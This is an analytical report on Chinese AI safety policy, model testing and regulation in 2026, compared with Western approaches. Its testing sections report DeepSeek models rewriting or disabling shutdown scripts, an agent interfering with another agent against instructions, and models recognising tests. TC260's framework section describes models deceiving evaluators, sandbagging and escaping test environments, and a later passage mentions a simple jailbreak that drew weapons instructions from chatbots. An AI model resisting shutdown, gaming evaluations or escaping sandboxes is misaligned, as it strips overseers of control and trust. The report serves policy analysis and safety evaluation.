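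Zhipu, now Z.ai, made a more demanding promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Two years later, neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud nor DeepSeek had published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts, including Zeng Yi, to grade nine companies. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek got an F.

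Western companies got low grades too. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral also got an F, and the best grade, Anthropic's, was a C+. But the index criticized only the Chinese companies for leaving severe risks to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity". A Chinese executive might reply that the state expects companies to follow the regulator, but that only works as a safety strategy if the regulator is watching for the same risks.

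Companies did more in the second half of 2026. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because it judged the model very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Z.ai first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and finally published the weights. Tse and colleagues, who include three Z.ai employees, present this as an example of staged release.

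Delaying publication of the weights was a small but real disadvantage for Z.ai, which competes on speed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks, and that these limits are permanent. Z.ai's limits lasted only until it published the weights, although the delay gave testers a chance to find problems.

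Some of the steps other companies have taken address severe risks more directly than others. In October, AI Safety in China reported that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyber offence. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, but most of the work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is finding, generating and cleaning training data. Good data can make a model safer, but ByteDance would need this department even if it had no interest in preventing loss of control.

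Outside testing is a more informative change. Tencent had two safety companies, Alice and Beijing-based Fangcun AI, assess its Hy4 model before releasing the weights, according to *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report from Báo Mới. DeepSeek had reportedly tested earlier models for severe risks without publishing the results. In 2026 it commissioned Concordia to test its flagship V4 Pro and agreed to let the findings be published without its approval.

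### What the tests found

Of the main testers, CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, has the closest ties to the state. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models (nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek). It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The tests measured how safely models handle computer code, so a "high" rating doesn't mean that a model could escape control or help to build a weapon. CAICT anonymises most of its results to the benefit of companies, which avoid embarrassment, but customers can't tell which two models were rated high.

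Some of CAICT's other work shows that censorship and technical safety can overlap closely. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and it labelled this a new type of "content security risk". CAICT also found that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it.

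In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, but the first results of the year covered agents that run on phones and other devices. AI Safety in China said it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of new risks and publish the results.

Concordia runs a broader public effort, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers in four areas: cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. A model's risk index in each area rises with its dangerous abilities and falls as its safeguards improve, so a very capable model can still have a low index. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices, while DeepSeek's and Alibaba's rose and then fell. Over the previous year, the highest index recorded had risen by 50% for loss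 of control and by 17% to 38% in the other areas, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Testers choose such a threshold to mark when a model has scored badly enough on a set of tests to deserve closer attention. Crossing it doesn't establish that the model could cause a disaster in practice, and it doesn't oblige the developer to do anything. Concordia also launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may account for part of the jump.

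The most detailed public results for a single Chinese model come from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The August version of V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested. When testers adapted their attacks to get around its safeguards, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Protections added around the model recovered 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

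Concordia also tested whether the model would resist being switched off. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that Fangcun found something similar in a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. That model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

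The drop to 2% suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task, rather than pursuing survival for its own sake. This is somewhat reassuring, since a clear instruction nearly solved the problem, but it only helps if someone remembers to give the instruction. In another of Fangcun's tests, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory even though it had been told not to interfere.

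Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. This might make a model behave better than it would in ordinary use, or lead it to treat the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often DeepSeek's customers would see this behaviour, and could be too high or too low.

DeepSeek paid for Concordia's assessment, but the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not change the findings. A bigger weakness is that Concordia could only access the model through the same kind of interface that customers use. Under Concordia's own open-weight framework, published the same month, audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights, because attackers will have it too. By that standard, the assessment probably understates what a determined attacker could do with V4 Pro. The assessment also appeared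 about three months after DeepSeek released the model.

Concordia exists to promote AI safety, which gives it a reason to emphasise risk. It also has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Besides testing models, it publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter and an annual survey, *State of AI Safety in China*. The newsletter announced the survey's 2026 edition in July. In October, Concordia briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). Much of what foreigners know about Chinese work on severe risks therefore comes through one organisation that wants this work to grow. This could make the Chinese AI safety community look larger or more central than it is, though it is no reason to doubt Concordia's test results.

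### Influence on policy

There is decent evidence that officials listen to these researchers. Zheng's Politburo briefing is one example. The acknowledgments in TC260's governance framework also include leading research labs, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The CAC published a commentary on its website in which Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote that the framework's aims include the long-term survival of humanity, China Daily reported. In March 2026, TC260 chose Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, to chair its new working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks.

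State media have also given these researchers some room to criticise Chinese products. In September the Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA. But it later ran a friendly interview with Fangcun about its DeepSeek tests, *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. In the interview, Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, said that supervision might have to extend to AI development itself if models start helping to build their successors. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, took care to say that the problems were common to large models, not specific to DeepSeek. Describing a shared technical problem without accusing a national champion seems to be a workable way to raise the subject in China.

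It is harder to show that the researchers have changed what the state does. Officials may have promoted people like Zhou because incidents elsewhere had already worried them, in which case the appointments reflect official concern more than they cause it. TC260's first published list of priorities after Zhou's appointment included agent safety, guardrails, human-like AI services and data protection. It did not name loss of control or biological weapons, although standards for agents and guardrails could help with both. Chinese scientists have persuaded officials to include severe risks in frameworks and test plans, but it is less clear that they could persuade anyone to stop a release.

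## What do China's rules require, and how do they differ from Western approaches?

Companies must satisfy Chinese regulators before opening a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, so regulators can stop a release. But most of their AI-specific powers apply only to public services, so a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house has few duties under Chinese AI law. The same is true in much of the West.

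In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's research, Kwan Yee Ng sorts Chinese policy into layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Severe AI risks, such as models that deceive or escape, appear almost entirely in the voluntary layers, so it is a serious mistake to quote those documents as if they were law.

### What the law requires

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other agencies put into force in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. A company that develops such a system without offering it to the public is exempt.

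Before launch, the provider of a service that could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. The filing usually includes the company's assessment of its own model, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. After launch, the provider must deal with illegal content, protect users and label what the model generates.

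Chinese regulators can make an AI service provider explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst and founder of Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that this lets regulators scrutinise how a company trained the underlying model, even though the rules regulate the company as a service provider.

For the assessment, companies use the national standard with the bank of at least 2,000 test questions and the list of 31 risks. The standard is formally a recommendation, but the assessment is compulsory, so few companies could afford to ignore it. It sets no overall share for political questions. TC260's technical document of February 2024, from which the standard developed, did set minimums, and these allow a rough estimate:

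- at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks under "core socialist values", or 400 in total
- at least 50 on each of nine kinds of discrimination, or 450
- at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks, or 280

In a bank of exactly 2,000 questions, at least 20% would concern core socialist values. A company that used all its spare questions on this category could raise the share to almost two thirds. The strictly political share is smaller, because the category's eight risks include terrorism and obscenity as well as subversion and separatism. The 2024 document also limited unnecessary refusals. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer, which included questions about China's political system and history.

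The 31 risks do not include loss of control. The test covers what a model says, so a model could pass it and still be very good at breaking out of a sandbox.

The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also concern content. Providers must put a visible or audible label on synthetic material and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The labels could help people recognise a forged video of a leader, the danger Chen Yixin put first.

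The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the highest-ranking of these texts but adds the least. Its new Article 20 promises state support for AI research, better ethics rules and stronger risk monitoring. AI Safety in China points out that the article is in a chapter on what the state will support and that it creates no new binding obligations for developers.

Enforcement also seems to concentrate on content. People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* describes two cases. In one, police detained a man who used AI to invent a story about two punished officials. In the other, two people whose app produced obscene material were sentenced to prison. State media choose such cases to make a point, so they are a poor guide to what regulators do in private.

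### TC260's framework, from 1.0 to 3.0

TC260 has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, each during the annual national cybersecurity week. Version 1.0, published in September 2024, sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use, and "derivative" effects on society. The derivative group included job losses, electricity use and, as an extreme case, AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares this version to a declaration.

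Version 2.0, from September 2025, was closer to an instruction manual, with more than 30 safety measures for development, deployment, operation and use. For example, developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, and operators should keep logs. The technical measures included kill switches.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. In it, TC260 lists deceiving evaluators, concealing abilities and refusing instructions among the inherent risks of models, alongside made-up answers. A boxed passage describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores. The nearest equivalent two years earlier was a speculative remark about self-awareness.

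TC260 attributes these incidents to industry reports, and the break-in closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. So Chinese and American risk lists probably agree partly because people in both countries read about the same incidents. This is a fairly good reason to expect the agreement to last, as long as companies keep reporting them.

The new version also treats AI agents as a separate category. OhmyNews compares the appendix on agents to a personnel system, in which each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, needs human approval for risky actions, and loses its credentials when it is taken out of service. TC260 recognises that an agent with a legitimate task might attack a computer system without a human telling it to.

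The opening principles are less cautious than the boxed passages. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and describes preventing and defusing safety risks as the starting point and goal of the work. It wants prompt action against threats to "human survival and development", but for catastrophic risks it proposes studying what principles countries could agree on. It doesn't propose a capability level at which a developer must stop.

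None of this is binding. On the state broadcaster's programme *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the framework as a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. That gives companies a reason to follow it, particularly if they expect to need a regulator's goodwill. But Zhao notes that the framework does not give independent evaluators a legally enforceable right to keep examining a model during training.

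The Carnegie Endowment described version 2.0 as an account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks, which seems right for version 3.0 as well. Version 3.0 is very good evidence of what informed people near the regulator worry about, but much weaker evidence of what companies are required to do.

TC260's more practical documents also focus less on loss of control. Its September 2025 emergency response guidelines rank incidents on four levels. For example, mass misinformation that threatens national security is in the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is in the next. The guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and attacks on AI systems, but AI Safety in China found no reference to loss of control. Officials would have to grade such an incident under a scheme designed for other problems.

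### Legislation after 3 November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said the commission was speeding up AI legislation. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report, Wang promised safety standards and ethics guidance covering AI from development to operation. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods, continued support for open AI development until 2030, and regulatory sandboxes for particular industries, which are supervised trials that leave room for mistakes.

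This announcement described work in progress and followed a similar one six months earlier. In May, Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to the Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. Until then, Chinese officials had mostly added AI clauses to existing laws. A single AI law would change that method, but "legislation" could also mean more such clauses.

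The words "whole life cycle" could matter because they might bring development itself under binding rules. Much would depend on the exemptions. In a 2025 article in the journal Science, a group of Chinese lawyers and company experts, including the lead drafters of two model AI laws, praised China's current rules for exempting scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, but suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of possible extreme misuse. If a future law kept a broad research exemption, it could nominally cover the whole life cycle but not apply to a model that is never released outside the company. Concordia AI reported on new expert drafts in October 2026, but these don't bind the officials who write the bill.

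Two narrower projects are further along. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia said would be the world's first, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In late November the National Data Administration published draft data rules for comment. According to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report, AI companies must not generate content that endangers national security or goes against "mainstream values", but a company that has obeyed the law and taken reasonable precautions could face reduced or no liability. That would reward companies for building safeguards, mainly against the kinds of output that the CAC already tests for.

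### A dangerous model that stays in-house

Suppose a company trains a very large general-purpose model and finds that it can break into well-defended networks. The company decides not to release the model, but its engineers use it for their own work. The company's duties depend on where it operates.

| Place | What brings a company under the AI rules | Duties while the model stays in-house |
| --- | --- | --- |
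| China | A generative AI service for the public in mainland China | Possibly an ethics review, but no general duty to report what the model can do |
| European Union | Placing a model on the EU market, with extra duties if training used more than 10^25 computing operations | Probably none, if the use is purely internal |
| California | Training with more than 10^26 operations, with fuller duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A published safety framework that covers internal use, and regular risk summaries to the state |
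| US federal policy | No general trigger | None specific to frontier models; testing is by agreement |

In China, the company falls outside the Interim Measures because it offers no public service. TC260's framework includes safety checks during training, but only as guidance for developers. Its method for grading risk also suits this case poorly, because the grade depends on where people use an AI system, how intelligent the system is and how widely people use it, and a model that only a few engineers can access would rate low on the last factor.

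General cybersecurity law still applies, so the company can't use the model to break into other people's systems. If the model finds flaws in the company's own products, rules from 2021 require the company to report them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. If the model escapes and causes a serious network incident, the company must report that, usually within four hours. The government could therefore learn about these flaws or incidents before it learns that the model exists.

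The Chinese state probably has more power here than the written law suggests. A ministry that heard about the model could summon the company's managers and expect cooperation without citing an AI statute. But someone would have to tell the ministry first, and the rules don't clearly require anyone to report the model.

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. A developer whose model passes the computing threshold must test it, reduce its "systemic risks" and report serious incidents, and must notify the European Commission early if it plans to sell the model. But these duties apply only to companies that put models on the EU market. The Act's preamble exempts a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. If our company's engineers used the model to write software for sale in Europe, lawyers could dispute whether the exemption applied.

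California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers the example most directly. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from a model that gets around human oversight during internal use. It must also send summaries of its assessments of such risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. However, the company does the assessing itself, and the law gives the state no general power to make it stop.

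In 2023, President Biden issued a federal order requiring developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025. After version 3.0 of the Chinese framework came out, OhmyNews reported that the United States had no unified federal rules and relied instead on state laws, such as California's, and companies' own safety policies. Members of Congress were discussing developer audits, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence.

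The example shows more of a difference between California and the other three than between China and the West. None of the four would clearly require the company to stop using the model or let an independent evaluator examine it.

### What the rules protect and who checks

China's list of dangers is longer than the American one. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 includes the disaster scenarios that American politicians discuss and adds cognitive warfare, threats to cultural diversity and information cocoons, in which people see only what they already like. An appendix on trustworthy AI mentions respect for national sovereignty and a right not to take sides. OhmyNews concludes that Americans fear humans losing control of technology, while Chinese officials fear that it will move outside the order of state and society.

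The American debate about frontier models focuses largely on AI escaping human control, but the EU's AI Act, like China's rules, covers much more. It bans social scoring and some manipulative systems, and regulates AI used in hiring, education and policing. The EU and China differ more in whom their rules protect. European law gives individuals rights they can use against a government, including its police. Chinese rules also protect individuals, for example from discrimination and privacy violations, but they protect the political system too, by restricting what individuals can say with AI.

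The two countries differ more clearly in their proposals for evaluation. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China's state radio, CNR, describes a three-part system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledged that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. Any system for catching dangerous models needs these basic tests.

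Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They would examine training as it happens, whereas Chinese regulators usually review a model shortly before its launch. According to Zhao, the main difference is who gets access and when.

But Zhao also points out that Amodei's plan is a proposal, not American law. Comparing it with China's regulations makes the United States look stricter than it is. Chinese law requires assessments before public launch, and US federal law has no general equivalent. Shanghai AI Laboratory has also suggested thresholds at which developers should stop, but Chinese companies are free to ignore them, just as American companies are free to ignore Amodei's plan.

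The Chinese approach becomes weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights. Zhao notes that publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. Once other people run copies, the regulator no longer has the identifiable provider its rules depend on. Open weights are also hard to regulate under American rules, but the problem is more pressing for China because the leading American companies keep their weights private.

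### The dispute over slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his position had hardened because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei thought that within six to 12 months, stronger agents of that kind could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

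The proposal has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it follows its own safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree on.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China.

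Training would continue throughout. Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities so that safety researchers can catch up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies should pace frontier development.

The essay also contained a plan for staying ahead of China. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese companies and stop them from copying American models. He was therefore saying both that China was too dangerous to be allowed to lead and that its cooperation was necessary. A reader in Beijing could reasonably pay more attention to the first point.

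When a reporter asked about the essay two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Zhao reads this as a response to how Amodei had described China, not as a position on any particular way of slowing AI, though many people took it as a rejection of the slowdown.

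Guo's remarks at his next press conference support Zhao's reading. On 15 September he said that the speed of AI development made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He was again answering a question about American warnings, this time from researchers who had said that AI might kill everyone. Guo accepted that AI could get out of control and proposed regulation and UN-led cooperation, but he didn't offer to slow development.

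Trump was harsher about the proposal than Guo was. On the same day as the "fearmongering" remark, he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. According to Lee, Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described similar positions in November.

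Both governments, then, oppose slowing frontier development, and the heads of two leading American AI companies disagree with them. Lee warns against reading too much into this agreement between the governments. Trump opposes restraint because he wants to win a race, whereas Chinese officials want AI to spread quickly under the Party's control. Those different reasons could lead to different policies if China took a clear lead or an AI system damaged something important in either country.

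Western approaches differ from one another. The EU imposes binding duties for the most capable models on its market, California relies mainly on transparency, and Trump's government opposes international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and the two governments are further apart on this than on slowing down AI development. Amodei continued to press for legislation and published a set of principles in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

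The two countries also show signs of agreeing on testing. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chinese regulators already require some testing before release, so Bessent's description is closer to China's current practice than to US federal law. The two sides could still test for different things. The results an American evaluator gets from a Chinese company might cover several hundred questions about core socialist values but not whether the model can escape from a sandbox.

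A pacing agreement would need much more than this, including a way for each country to check what the other was training. China's reply to Amodei is weak evidence of how it would respond if the American government offered such an agreement, because Amodei runs a company and the government has never made that offer.

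## Which of China's intentions cannot be read from the public record?

A formal American offer to slow AI development together would force Chinese leaders to show what they would give up. Without one, outsiders have to guess from speeches, regulations and company behaviour. They can't tell whether the leadership fears loss of control enough to make sacrifices to prevent it, or whether its safety diplomacy is sincere. They also don't know whether China will keep publishing its best models once they become dangerous, or whether it would agree, while behind the United States, to limits that foreigners can check.

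Secrecy is the main obstacle to reading China's intentions. Outsiders see the speeches the leadership approves, but not the arguments that came before them, the proposals it turned down or the model releases it quietly stopped. Leaders would publish many of these speeches whatever they believed.

Xi said in July that AI should always remain under human control. Leaders who feared runaway AI would certainly say this, but leaders who only wanted to look responsible would probably say it too. If, to use invented numbers, the second group would say it perhaps nine times in ten, a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the fear was real should move only to about 53%. If Beijing instead cancelled a profitable release and gave loss of control as the reason, and frightened leaders would do that three times in ten but image-conscious leaders once in 20, the same reader should move from 50%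 to about 86%. Actions that require a sacrifice are much better evidence than speeches, but secrecy hides some of them, since a company that stops a release on a ministry's orders can call it a business decision.

### Would the leadership pay to prevent loss of control?

Some official texts suggest real alarm. The Qiushi essay mentioned a threat to human survival, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0 of TC260's framework. Leaders who shared this alarm should be willing to accept slower growth to reduce the danger.

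They may instead think the danger is too distant to justify giving up much to prevent it. CAICT's "medium-low" rating in 2025 fits this view, as do the AI+ adoption targets.

Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who edits translations of Chinese technology policy, offers another explanation in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He reports that several Chinese experts expect Americans to encounter any extraordinary danger first, because American models are ahead. Silicon Valley usually estimates the lead at about six months. Chinese officials could then watch what goes wrong, learn from the American response and block their own companies' next releases if necessary.

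This "fast follower" explanation probably fits the record best, because it accounts for both the alarming language and the shortage of binding limits. As a safety strategy, though, fast following works only if the first accident is survivable, Americans disclose it, and six months is enough time to respond. If an American accident revealed a danger that Moonshot's Kimi K3 shared, Beijing couldn't retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

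Draft export controls from October 2026 would ban companies from exporting AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping sandboxes and copying itself, according to a summary in Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. But a Chinese company could still build such a system and run it in China. A model that escapes its operators is dangerous wherever they are, so an export ban fits a fear of hostile users better than a fear of loss of control.

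Beijing has shown that it will slow AI down for a risk it feels strongly about. According to Colville in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, the State Council called in October for a "steady and cautious" pace of adoption in labour-intensive industries and for job-risk assessments of projects likely to cause major employment shocks. Beijing has announced no equivalent measures for the risk of humans losing control of AI.

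A binding limit on what companies may train or run internally, imposed before any major American AI accident, would be strong evidence that China's leadership is willing to slow AI development for the sake of safety. The same limit imposed just after such an accident would fit the fast-follower explanation. If a serious accident led only to more guidance, the leadership would probably still regard the danger as remote.

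### Is China's safety diplomacy sincere?

The hopeful case relies mainly on what Chinese officials have said. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, collected such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In one, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. In another, China's UN ambassador Zhang Jun said in 2023 that humanity must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

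These examples show that Chinese officials didn't invent the concern for the 2026 summits. But they addressed every official statement in the memo at least partly to foreigners. MIRI needs China to be willing to join a halt, because a halt would fail without it, and its memo omits the AI+ targets and other evidence that China might be unwilling.

The sceptics also have aims of their own. CNAS wants Washington to assess Chinese models within 72 hours of release and to set up a classified testing programme, and both are easier to justify if the models look threatening. Its *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Party treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition, but a government can do that and still be afraid of losing control of AI. Much of the paper's evidence concerns the models themselves. It cites, for instance, a US government finding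 that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That is a good reason to be careful with DeepSeek, but it doesn't show what Xi believes.

In a late 2025 article for the China Media Project, Colville summed up the sceptical view as "China first, not safety first". Colville got DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots to give instructions for making weapons and drugs, using a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. The article also quoted an expert commentary, published with China's AI safety framework, which said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad.

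The commentary is probably the best evidence that reputation is one of the motives, because it appeared alongside the policy rather than in a critic's analysis. It doesn't show that the safety work is fake, since wanting a reputation for safety is a good reason to do real safety work. Weak safeguards wouldn't show that either, because a company might lack the money or skill to build better ones. The China Media Project focuses on official language, so its researchers are likely to notice a political motive before a technical one.

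China's wider diplomacy clearly seeks influence. In July, 29 countries signed up as founding members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises to help developing countries gain access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, has written that countries that receive Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes this as an unusually explicit account of the strategy.

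Chinese officials often raise safety and trade complaints in the same speech. At a UN cybersecurity body in July, the foreign ministry's Wang Lei accused "a certain country" of pressing others to adopt its digital infrastructure. Wang also criticised the United States for leaving AI governance to a few companies that launch models with cybersecurity risks, according to Colville's *China's "Digital Sovereignty" Push Against US Tech; Anthropic's Safety Trap; Kimi-K3 Kerfuffle*. Many American safety advocates would agree with the second complaint, but it is also useful to a government that wants other countries to buy less American technology.

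China's own draft export controls make it harder for China to discredit American ones, if that is its aim. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that one threshold in the draft matches the figure in President Biden's 2023 order. It would be hard for Chinese officials to object to export controls in general, though they can still object to controls aimed at China. A commentary on the Hong Kong site HK01 welcomed the draft for giving China bargaining chips to match American limits on semiconductors.

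Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat now at the research organisation GovAI, thinks both governments may want to "talk but do nothing". Kimmel suggests they might want something to announce after a difficult summit, a reputation as a responsible power, or a way to stall binding rules. China's diplomacy is most likely partly sincere and partly self-interested. Its leaders can pursue safety, standing and trade relief together until they have to give up one to get another.

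New American restrictions in November could provide such a test. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) reported that Washington had limited Chinese companies' remote access to advanced Nvidia chips. If Chinese officials still quietly share useful test results about dangerous models, without asking for chips in return, that would be strong evidence of sincerity. If they demand chips for every exchange, trade is probably their main purpose. A complete break would be harder to interpret. China suspended climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, even though climate change harms China too.

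### Will China keep publishing its best models?

Chinese arguments for open weights start from a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Publishing models lets developers around the world improve them and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to run them well. Openness also helps companies win customers who distrust them. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning access to a model that stays on the company's own servers.

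There is also a security argument for openness. A bank, ministry or army that has the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access. According to Cheung and Wang, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" at a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court convened in May. This argument helps explain why the Party, which values control, tolerates the release of models that it can't recall.

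A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models adds little danger, because few people have the hardware to run them at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. This argument is less convincing than the others. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

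The Chinese case against unlimited openness comes mainly from lawyers and scientists. Gu also warned the roundtable that neither developers nor regulators can see where published weights go. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- basic models, which companies could publish after filing with regulators
- frontier models, which would need a security assessment and face export controls
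- core technology that affects national security, which companies would normally keep closed

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become capable of real harm.

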